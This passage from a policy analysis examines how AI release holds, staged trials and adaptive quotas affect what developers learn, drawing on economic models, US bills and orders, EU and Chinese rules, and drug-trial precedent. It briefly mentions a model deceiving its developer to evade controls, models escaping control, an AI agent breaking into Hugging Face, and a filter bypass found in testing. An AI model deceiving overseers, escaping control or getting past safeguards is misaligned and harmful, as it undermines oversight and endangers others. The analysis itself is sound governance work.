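Much depends on that condition. If a 5% trial exposes harm with probability *r*, it is worth 0.19 + 0.54*r* when people can stop using the AI. A hold whose tests find harm with the same probability is worth almost the same, 0.18 + 0.54*r*. The main reason to prefer a limited release to a hold is therefore that real users may reveal things that testers can't. If tests find harm half the time, the trial must also find it about half the time to be worth as much as the hold. The planner can also do both. If each independently finds half of the harmful cases, together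 they find three quarters, and the combination is worth about 0.60.

Most releases are only partly reversible. If η is the chance that people can't go back (Acemoglu and Lensman's notation), full release is worth 0.92 − 0.54η and the informative trial is worth 0.73 − 0.03η, so the trial is better once η is above about 37%. A company can withdraw a hosted AI model, so η may be low for a faulty answer about tax, but it may be much higher for a habit that millions of people have formed.

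The answer is also sensitive to the chance of harm. If that chance is 30% and people can stop using the AI, full release is worth 0.43 and the fully informative trial 0.62. Nobody can estimate the chance that a new AI model is harmful precisely enough to tell 20% from 30%, which seems a good reason to favour a trial whenever it would reveal much.

If the trial uses downloadable weights and copies spread from the first 5% of users to everyone, the trial is worth 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, however much it reveals. The hold with moderately good tests is then clearly the best choice in the example.

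### How large should a trial be?

Gans's assumption about how learning depends on scale makes small trials look almost useless, which is much too pessimistic for failures that any user might meet. Five per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 40 million people, enough by the usual detection formula to reveal a failure that affects one user in 13 million. His assumption is closer to the truth for effects that appear only when nearly everybody uses AI, such as employers no longer trusting cover letters.

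Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for both. They give a trial with *n* users this chance of producing a useful result:

π(*n*) = (*n*/κ)^α, up to a maximum of 1

Here κ is the smallest trial that is certain to produce a result, and α, which is below 1, determines how much the first few users reveal. When α is close to 0, even a tiny trial almost always produces a result. If only a trial of the whole population is certain to produce one, a 5% trial does so 22% of the time when α is 0.5 and 74% of the time when α is 0.1. In the worked example, the 5% trial would be worth 0.31 and 0.59 respectively.

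The regulator lets everyone use a product at once if its expected benefit exceeds the harm it is expected to do to users and everybody else. Otherwise it caps the number of users in the first period, studies the result, and then either approves the product for general release or withdraws it. The best size for the trial is:

*n* = κ(αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

*N* is the population, and Λ is the gain the regulator expects later from a useful result, divided by the loss it expects now for each extra user. Suppose a trial of 20% of the population is certain to produce a useful result, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.2. The best trial then covers 5% of people and has a 50% chance of producing a useful result. If Λ doubles, the best trial grows to 20%, and if Λ halves, it shrinks to 1.25%. A regulator therefore shouldn't use the same trial size for every AI model.

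Guerreiro and colleagues also consider making developers pay for the harm they do. This works if the regulator and the developer agree about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too widely. The regulator could instead charge in advance and add a surcharge for optimistic developers, but developers would then pretend to be more worried than they are. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns. A cap on users followed by an approval decision avoids all these problems, because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

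This result depends heavily on Guerreiro and colleagues judging every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. They also assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator. If a developer were optimistic because it knew more than the regulator, the same rule would keep a safe product from most people for a period and might force its withdrawal. They accept that liability works better when courts can enforce damages and developers know much more than regulators.

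Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as this kind of trial, although Anthropic designed it mainly to repair software. They also differ from Gans on products that nobody can withdraw. They would allow those whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and ban the rest, with no trial. They treat the first release as final for everyone, whereas Gans's planner can still keep the AI from people who haven't yet adopted it. Publishing a model's weights is closer to the case Guerreiro and colleagues describe, and offering a hosted service to a few companies is closer to Gans's.

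### A quota that changes with the evidence

In the other three models, the regulator or planner can see what people have learned. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the developer learns in private and prefers to go further than the regulator would like. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case.

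They propose a fixed fee and a hard quota. If *l* measures how far development or deployment has gone, the developer pays the same fee for any *l* up to the limit *L* and can't go beyond *L* at any price. Because the fee doesn't rise with *l*, the developer may still choose to stop if it gets bad news. The regulator is more cautious than the developer, so it will welcome any early stop the developer chooses.

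The limit guards against a developer that is only just optimistic enough to continue. Suppose a disaster would be sudden, like a pandemic or a financial crash. Each month without one makes the developer a little more confident, and it keeps going when a regulator with the same confidence would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this pattern can produce unbounded losses if the regulator lets the developer do as it likes. A steady tax on each extra step doesn't change the pattern, because the developer continues whenever it is confident enough that doing so is worth the tax.

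*L* is the level that maximises the expected gains of developer and regulator together, judged by what the regulator believes. For a simple illustration, suppose both gain *l* if the technology is safe and lose *l* if it isn't, and the regulator also counts an outside harm of *l*² in the unsafe case. If *s* is the chance that the technology is safe, the best limit is:

*L* = (2*s* − 1)/(1 − *s*)

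The limit is 1.3 units when *s* is 70%, 3 when *s* is 80% and 8 when *s* is 90%. A modest change in the regulator's confidence can therefore justify a large change in how many people may use a product.

This is why Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive quota when the regulator also learns. The quota should rise as the regulator becomes more confident, fall as it becomes less so, and depend only on the regulator's beliefs, not the developer's. For an AI model, a government might start with 100 organisations, allow 1,000 if its own testers and the first users find nothing serious, and keep the limit at 100 if they do. This makes the regulator's expertise very important, because an agency that learns nothing has no basis for changing the quota.

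Koh and Sanguanmoo treat development as irreversible, since people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. Lowering the quota therefore stops a developer sooner but doesn't undo development that has already happened. With a hosted AI model, a regulator could also order the company to reduce the number of users.

### What the models leave out

**Competition.** Gans models one planner, and Guerreiro and colleagues model one developer, so neither accounts for competing developers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replied to Acemoglu and Lensman that the case for moving faster is stronger if a rival nation has "less aligned" values. If a competitor sells a similar product during a hold, the harm may happen anyway, and the hold in the worked example loses much of its value of 0.45. Rivals can also make a trial less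 useful, because a company that fears losing customers has a reason to report good results quickly.

**Catastrophe.** In the worked example, damage grows in proportion to use, and a 20% chance of losing 4 counts the same in the first period as a 0.8% chance of losing 100. When people can stop using the AI, the rarer, much worse harm raises the value of full release from 0.92 to 1.09, because the AI is more likely to be harmless. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the form of the damage and people's aversion to risk matter greatly, but neither they nor Gans includes risk aversion.

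A planner could include the full harm of a catastrophe in *d*. If *d* were a million times the benefit, Gans's rule would allow full release only when the chance of harm was below about 2 in a million, and no one can establish a chance that low for a new AI model. A 5% trial might also carry far more than 5% of the risk, because one user with a pathogen recipe could do nearly all the damage. Who takes part therefore matters more than how many do, and a trial among vetted hospitals could be much safer than one open to the first applicants.

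**New versions.** In these models, a trial tests one product and its results determine what happens to that product. An AI developer may change the product during the trial or replace it soon afterwards. If only half of the findings of a fully informative trial apply to the version that goes on sale, the value of the 5% trial in the example falls from 0.73 to 0.46, about the same as the value of the hold.

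The longer people will use a product, the less a month's delay matters and the more it matters to get the release decision right. Gans's two periods are equally long, which roughly fits a 30-day trial of an AI model whose successor arrives about 65 days after it. If people instead used the AI for 11 months after a one-month trial, the second period would count 11 times as much as the first. When people can stop using the AI, full release would then be worth 9.00 and the informative trial 8.81, so the trial would lose 2% of the value rather than 21%. When they can't stop, full release would be worth 2.40 and the trial 8.48.

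**Preparation.** None of the four models lets people use a hold to prepare for a release, for example by patching software. Gans considers policies that reduce the damage AI can do and finds that they can partly replace learning. In the worked example, reducing the damage *d* from 4 to 2 lowers the value of knowing for certain whether the AI is harmful from 0.54 to 0.18. A hold that gave defenders time to repair their systems could therefore be worthwhile even if it revealed nothing new about the AI model.

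## Which holds in force or proposed would also block limited release?

A developer loses much less evidence from real-world use during a hold if chosen customers can use the model while the public waits. The loss also depends on whether the rule is binding, how long the hold lasts, and whether anyone has to collect that evidence. The current American scheme is voluntary and its hold is fairly short, but as written the hold also applies to chosen customers.

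### The American order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The developer of such a model may then let the government examine it for up to 30 days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* places those days "before developers plan to release the models to other trusted partners", which in turn comes before public release.

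The 30-day limit covers only the government's own access, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners then have the model to themselves. If a developer used all 30 days and then kept the model with its partners for 13 days, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, the public would wait 43 days. The developer would then learn on day 63 anything that takes 20 days of public use to learn. If it settles its next design on day 60, that is three days too late, whereas a plain 30-day hold would have left 10 days to spare. The developer would start learning what it can from the partners soon after day 30.

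The wait could have been longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft gave the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. Under that draft, the same developer could have settled its next design a month before any outside partner had access to the model.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the order doesn't define "trusted partners", so it isn't clear who has to wait during the first 30 days. A security firm that attacks a model on the developer's behalf is arguably a contractor, not a partner receiving a release, but a hospital that wants to try the model on its own records probably is a partner. On this reading, the developer can still look for jailbreaks during the 30 days, but it can't see how outsiders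 use the model in their own work.

Nobody has to collect evidence from the partners either. According to BGR, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Partners would get the model to protect themselves, as in Project Glasswing, and the developer would learn whatever they chose to report.

Developers can choose not to participate. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Levi and colleagues see no penalty for staying out, though a company that did so might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

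So far the government's actions have been both looser and stricter than the order's text. In June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to approved partners first, which let some outsiders in early but kept everyone else out until officials agreed. The Center for American Progress says the administration's go-ahead in July formalised government approval for public releases. The suspension of Fable 5 rested on export controls, which are binding. A developer that relied on the order's word "voluntary" would have misjudged both cases.

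The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Three days after that deadline, five Democratic senators complained that basic questions remained about the order's implementation (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In their letter, which Gillibrand's office published, they asked which officials decide on release, customer access and continued use, and under what legal authority. A developer planning a trial with 20 customers would have needed the same answers.

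### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House's Super Intelligence Force now wants frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to do so and to form internal safety teams, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

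These deadlines apply to how a company runs itself, not to when it releases a model, so they don't hold back any release. They could even improve the evidence. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was assigned at the Force's first meeting to set up ways to report incidents. Incident reports would include only failures that somebody recognised, though.

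### When does a trial count as deployment?

A law that restricts "deployment" may also restrict a trial with chosen users, depending on how it defines the word. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July, defines it unusually clearly. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the developer provides it "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model."

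Under this definition, letting 20 hospitals use a model for everyday work is deployment, however strict the conditions, but paying a laboratory to test it is not. Project Glasswing would have counted as deployment because the partners' main job was to repair software. The GPT-5.6 preview is harder to classify because the definition doesn't specify whose purpose matters. OpenAI wanted to find out whether its safeguards interrupted normal work, while the partners presumably wanted to do that work.

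The exception protects testing better than it protects evidence from real-world use, which comes from people pursuing their own purposes. A developer could probably get some of that use covered by enrolling customers in a formal study and recording what happens. That might be good, because the developer would then have to plan what it wanted to learn.

The definition does little to block limited release under the July bill, which holds nothing back by default. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) criticises the bill for not requiring anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. The bill relies instead on independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that the government would license and developers would pay. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce,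 who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An emergency order could therefore stop a limited release, but only after somebody had found such a risk.

The bill also has a provision that would suit staged releases. It treats a significant change in how a developer deploys a model as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The examples are publishing the weights, adding a feature, and letting customers retrain the model. Going from 50 customers to the whole public isn't among them, but it could qualify. The developer would then have to reassess the risk, and could draw on the first customers' experience to do so.

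Some of the evidence that the July bill calls for can come only from use. The bill requires developers to plan how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls when it isn't in a test designed to provoke such deception. A developer would still have to monitor a model after it had behaved well in tests.

Trahan released a revised version in November that adds catastrophic risks from self-improving AI, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revision still contains no binding federal safety standards.

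### Bills that require a review first

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reports. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model, and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But a licence could restrict limited release more than current practice does. If the MONITOR Act required approval for any supply to a third party, which the FRONTIER Act counts as deployment, even the companies that previewed GPT-5.6 would have had to wait.

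The SAFE AI Act would intervene even earlier. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, followed by a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This is the only one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe as testing models before staff use, and OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model during staff use.

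The amount of evidence lost would depend on how quickly the evaluators worked. Anthropic's first review before internal use took 24 hours, and evaluators already in the building could examine snapshots of a model during training. At that speed, the developer would lose almost no evidence. If the review took 30 days, staff, partners and the public would all start using the model a month later, and until then the developer would have only test results.

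The SAFE AI Act would partly compensate for this by letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capability. If the next model also has to wait, developers can still apply lessons learned late from the current one. The bill's sponsors also promise incident reporting. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says the aim is for companies to show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use". Her wording would leave room for narrower use beforehand.

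Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. OpenAI has recently launched a flagship model every 65 days, and at that rate it would release about eight more before the testing rules applied.

### Proposals from companies and a think tank

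Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a review of up to 30 days, the same limit as in the June order. That is short enough for lessons learned quickly from public use to reach the next model.

Anthropic's framework for regulating advanced AI, published in June 2026, reportedly sets a deadline for evaluators and lets the developer release the model if they miss it. The company can then still gather evidence from real-world use when an agency is slow, but the public loses the protection of the review. Delays are probably more likely with models that are hard to evaluate.

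In October, Anthropic confirmed that it had also given members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would periodically assess each company and its models and report any such risk within 72 hours.

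This draft would rarely interfere with any release, limited or not. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The second point seems right, at least if the draft replaced the powers the government already uses. Officials would have struggled to show that the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards imminently threatened 50 lives, because Anthropic could reproduce the results with weaker models.

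Sexton's proposal for Third Way would require a favourable answer to the question "Is this model safe to release?" before any frontier model launched, and a model that failed couldn't go to the public. But he also wants models released in tiers, starting with the defenders of critical infrastructure, with evaluation continuing after release. He wants decisions to be time-bound and as reversible as possible.

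Sexton sets no length for the review and doesn't say whether defenders get the model during it. If they do, his plan would preserve a good deal of evidence. If they must wait for the result, his first tier has the same weakness as the order's trusted partners. Defenders are also a narrow group to learn from, as Project Glasswing showed.

### European trials and Chinese registration

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed provisions on trials. Article 2 exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 permits such tests for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The developer submits a plan to a national authority and may usually begin if it gets no reply within 30 days. The trial can last six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more.

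Participants must generally give informed consent and can leave at any time. The developer has to supervise the trial, report serious incidents and make sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Act's definition of such a trial includes collecting reliable data. For gathering evidence, this rule is better than anything in the American proposals. A company can spend half a year watching its software sort real job applications before it has to meet the requirements for selling it.

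Article 60 fits frontier models badly, however. It covers testing a particular system for its intended purpose, and a model like GPT-5.6 has no single purpose. The EU has also postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now a developer has little reason to seek permission for a trial when it could start selling instead.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models don't require approval before release, so they don't block a limited release. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, try to make them fail, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties begin when a developer first supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. A limited release to a few European companies would probably trigger them.

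China has a binding hold. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the company must file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, a chatbot company registers with the Cyberspace Administration of China before opening to everyone. The Measures set no deadline for the assessment.

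Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer's staff can therefore use an unregistered model, and business customers can probably use one for internal work. The Measures don't mention invitation-only trials with consumers, and a few thousand invited strangers could well count as "the public". Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and to everyone at the end of August. Most of that trial took place before the Measures applied, so it doesn't show how officials would treat one today.

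Once a service is open, its provider must accept complaints and act on them. If the provider finds that the model has produced illegal content, it must stop this, correct the model and report to the authorities. These rules require providers to learn from use, but they focus them on what the government forbids people to read, and a chatbot that flatters its users wouldn't trigger them.

### Which designs lose the evidence?

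| Rule | Binding? | Length of the hold | Selected users meanwhile? | Evidence the rule calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | No | Up to 30 days, then a partner stage with no limit | After the first stage | Government tests of hacking ability |
| White House accord | No | None | Yes | Outside audits, with incident reports planned |
| FRONTIER Act | If passed | None without an emergency order | Yes | Audits and a plan for incidents |
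| MONITOR Act | If passed | Until approval | Depends on what counts as a release | Independent evaluation |
| SAFE AI Act | If passed | Until the model passes | Not before government tests, which also precede staff use | Government tests and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft bill | If passed | None without an imminent risk | Yes | Periodic evaluation |
| Third Way's plan | If adopted | Time-bound, no figure | Defenders come first | Evaluation before and after release |
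| EU, high-risk trials | Yes | Up to 30 days to approve the plan | Yes, for six months or more | Trial data and serious incidents |
| EU, general-purpose models | Yes | None | Yes | Evaluation and serious incidents |
| China's Measures | Yes | Until registration | Staff and probably businesses | Security assessment, then complaints |

Approval without a deadline is the design most likely to lose evidence, especially if it covers trials as well as general release. This may happen even when reviewers want to move quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, points out that such an approval requirement works only as well as CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories.

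If each of the five launched a model every 65 days, or about 28 a year in total, and each review took 30 days, CAISI would need to run an average of 2.3 reviews at once to keep up. If it had enough staff for only two, it would finish one every 15 days, or about 24 a year, and the backlog would grow by nearly four models annually. After a year, a new model would wait about eight weeks for its review to begin and another 30 days for the result, roughly 86 days in total. Its developer would have finished the successor by then.

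Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, or about $530,000 for each of the 28 launches if CAISI spent it all on them. He wants at least $100 million a year, or about $3.6 million per launch. This funding may matter more for limiting lost evidence than whether the law allows 30 days or 60.

A limited release would also provide evidence from real-world use while a model waits for review. If 50 organisations could use a model from the day it joined the queue, the developer would have 86 days of their experience to learn from before the review ended, and the reviewers could use that evidence too. The June order gives trusted partners access only after the government's 30 days, so officials can't learn from the partners' work while testing a model. If the first tests found nothing alarming, those partners could start in the second week under close monitoring, without lengthening the public's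 wait.

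## How could a hold be written to keep evidence from use?

Medicine has the most experience of exposing people to a risky product a few at a time. Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review it. The FDA can respond with a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, but it rarely does. The FDA's *Step 3* describes the stages that follow:

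| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Dose and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, more safety data | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, rarer and slower side effects | 25% to 30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Continued safety | |

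At those rates, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3.

Seriously ill patients can sometimes get a drug outside a trial, through expanded access. According to the FDA's *IND Applications for Clinical Treatment (Expanded Access)*, they must have no comparable alternative, the possible benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with the trials. Expanded access yields poor evidence. The FDA's *Expanded Access* explains that these patients may be sicker than trial volunteers and may be taking other drugs, so it is hard to tell whether the new drug caused a particular harm. Anthropic's Project Glasswing resembled expanded access more than a trial, because the partners got Mythos Preview to meet their own needs.

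Safety monitoring of a drug continues after approval. The FDA's *Step 5* says that nobody can know everything about a drug's safety when it goes on sale. Trials may last weeks or months for a drug that people will take for years, and FDA slides on drug safety say that patients at complex stages of a disease often don't take part.

A 2017 *JAMA* study by Downing and colleagues (abstract in katheride's *Hot Topics*, a medical college library's research digest) measured how much trials before approval leave undiscovered. It followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning on the label or an official safety communication. Half of those drugs had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval. Years of trials had missed a good deal, but only three of the 123 events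 were withdrawals.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on preliminary evidence. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, typically after 2.2 years. That percentage is higher than the one Downing and colleagues found, but the two aren't comparable because it includes ordinary new warnings, which they left out.

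### Where the comparison with drugs fails

An AI model changes too quickly to go through trials like these. A company that launched a flagship model every 65 days would release 5 to 22 more during a phase 3 trial of one to four years. Drug companies need the FDA's approval before they change a formula or a label, but AI developers change filters overnight.

Volunteers in a drug trial also accept a risk to themselves. If someone in an AI trial uses the model to attack a hospital, the patients never agreed to take part, and keeping the trial small doesn't limit how many of them could be harmed. Unlike a drug, a model might also behave better because it is in a trial.

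*Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for frontier AI, observes that in established approval regimes the most demanding stage by far is showing that a product meets the requirements. A drug company has to show a benefit for a named disease, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. An AI rule could still use medicine's approach of widening access in steps and monitoring afterwards, but each step would have to take days or weeks, and organisers would have to screen users for the harm they might do to others.

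### Does the hold cover chosen users?

If a hold covers only general release, developers can still gather evidence from selected customers. The argument for excluding all outsiders is that one bad customer may be enough to cause a disaster. Developers can't fully police even a small group because, as Solaiman points out, approved users can share passwords or screens with other people.

In medicine, no volunteer takes a new drug for 30 days, and then small trials begin. For AI, a week with no users except testers seems a reasonable compromise, at least if evaluators have already seen earlier versions. A week is long enough to run existing tests, and little evidence from use would be lost. If the testers found that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, only they would have access to it until the developer fixed the problem.

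### A fixed time or a required amount of evidence?

A hold of fixed length is predictable, but reviewers may approve a model because the deadline has arrived. Downing and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved close to its deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the usual rate, while those it reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the usual rate. This doesn't prove that deadlines cause bad decisions, since difficult drugs probably take longest to review, but it's a reason not to base approval on the deadline alone.

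Requiring a set amount of evidence avoids that problem but creates others. A developer could meet a quota of uses with trivial requests, or could wait months for enough customers of the right kind. The requirement would have to specify the kinds of use as well as the number.

Time matters in a different way if defenders need it to prepare. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a period when only selected defenders have the model. It gives them a head start only if they finish protecting their systems before the public release and before attackers get a similar model elsewhere. If defenders finish at an average rate µ, attackers find a substitute at an average rate λ, and the period lasts τ, the chance of this is:

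µ/(µ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(µ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, attackers take a little over a year on average (λ = 0.95 per year). If defenders took 60 days on average, a 30-day period would be long enough 38% of the time and a 90-day period 71%. Commey treats such inputs as illustrative and recommends tying the period to milestones such as tested patches.

The best design probably sets a date by which the reviewer must decide and a minimum amount of evidence. If the evidence is missing or a serious finding is unresolved, the reviewer could extend the hold once, for a fixed time and with written reasons. Meanwhile, the limit on the number of users could rise or fall with the results, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive quota.

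### Who chooses the users?

Developers know who wants a model and can start a trial quickly, but they have an interest in picking friendly customers. Governments can include organisations that the developer would overlook, and may know which applicants are dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run tiered access and sort users by purpose, from learning to frontier work.

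The GPT-5.6 preview shows what can go wrong when a government chooses who gets access to a model. On the day the preview began, OpenAI hadn't named any of the roughly 20 customers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). RUSI asks who sets such access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. It contrasts the classified threshold in the June executive order with the European Union's powers to examine models, which rest on published law.

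Published criteria and a lottery among qualified applicants would address much of this problem. The government could still veto an applicant, as long as it told them why.

A lottery among ordinary subscribers would also include people whom companies and officials wouldn't think to invite. If 35,000 people joined, OpenAI's estimates suggest that in a given week about 25 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 50 would show signs of suicidal planning, so the organisers would need clinicians on call from the start. Excluding anyone who seemed at risk would protect them at this stage, but vulnerable people would then first use the model after general release, when nobody would be monitoring them. A better approach would be to test the model on clinicians' cases first, as phase 1 trials usually start with healthy volunteers, and then recruit some patients through clinics that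 stay in touch with them.

### What must the developer record and share?

Reports of harm alone aren't enough to show how safe a model is. The FDA warns against using its public database of reported side effects by itself to judge a drug's safety. A trial can also record how many people used the model without trouble, which gives a rate of reported harm.

Hospitals have a useful precedent. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which every model must carry a label before it can appear on a clinician's screen. The label gives the model's version, intended use, known failures and performance in different groups of patients. Clinicians mark whether they agree with a result, correct it if necessary, and record what they did next. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a record of the model and filter versions, any refusal, the user's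 judgment of the response, and what happened afterwards.

Privacy limits the evidence a hold can keep, because a record detailed enough to explain a failure may contain a diagnosis or a company's secrets. Commey notes that hosted access can expose users' prompts to the provider even without a trial. A rule could leave the raw conversations with the developer for a short time, give the reviewer counts and redacted examples, and let an inspector read a sample on site. This would lose some evidence, mainly about harms that appear long after the developer has deleted the conversation. Participants who agreed to longer storage could provide some of that evidence.

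### What pauses, widens or ends a trial?

Decisions that the organisers write down in advance are harder to change when a launch is near. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes four stages for medical AI, starting with tests and a period of silent running. In this scheme, each transition between stages needs acceptance criteria set beforehand, a named person in charge, a way to go back, and a record of unresolved risks.

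But nobody can list every failure in advance, and a rival could trip an automatic trigger on purpose. It seems best to have a few automatic pauses for severe events, such as a model breaking into an outside system, and leave the rest to human judgement. Pauses should cover as little as possible. The FDA can require new studies or precautions, and only rarely asks a company to withdraw a drug.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither a developer's safety team nor its management should decide alone how much risk is acceptable. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting a model. The suspension of Fable 5 followed no such procedure. ABC News reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the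 Amazon research behind the suspension and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. Written reasons would have let Anthropic and outside experts test the government's case immediately.

Decisions also need a new review when circumstances change. Commey suggests one if someone publishes comparable model weights, running costs fall sharply, people remove the safeguards, or defenders fail to install the promised protection.

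### Testing the safeguards the public will get

Some trial users should have exactly the version that the developer plans to sell. The best argument for this is an incident in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with hosted commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. As Commey recounts, they finished the job with GLM 5.2, which they ran on their own computers. Customers using a version without safeguards would not have met such refusals.

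Defenders can reasonably object that they joined to fix their software and need the unrestricted model to do that. The developer could give them both versions and ask them to run a sample of their work through the public one.

Any rule also has to cover changes to the safeguards. If every change restarted the hold, developers would avoid making repairs, but if none did, the public might get an untested version. Developers could tighten filters immediately as long as they notified the reviewer, while looser filters or a retrained model would need a short recheck.

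### Does the successor wait?

Delaying the successor's training by the length of the hold would let its design benefit from public use of the held model, but inspectors would struggle to tell a training run for the successor from ordinary research. For a hold of about 30 days, the delay probably isn't worth the difficulty of enforcing it. If the reviewer extends the hold to 60 or 90 days, a matching delay in the successor's main training run makes much more sense.

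### One model, three steps

Suppose a company finishes a new hosted model on day 0 and expects to settle the design of its successor on day 60. The rule has three steps:

| Step | Days | Who uses the model besides staff |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0 to 7 | The government agency and three outside teams |
| Trial | 8 to 29 | 50 organisations and 35,000 subscribers |
| General release | From 30 | Everyone, with monitoring reports until day 120 |

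On day 0, the company freezes the model and gives testers the public version and a version without safeguards. It files a plan stating what it wants to learn, what will stop the trial and which employee can stop it.

On day 4, one team finds a prompt that gets past the filter on hacking. The company repairs the filter the next day, and on day 6 the team fails to repeat the attack. The agency allows the trial on day 7.

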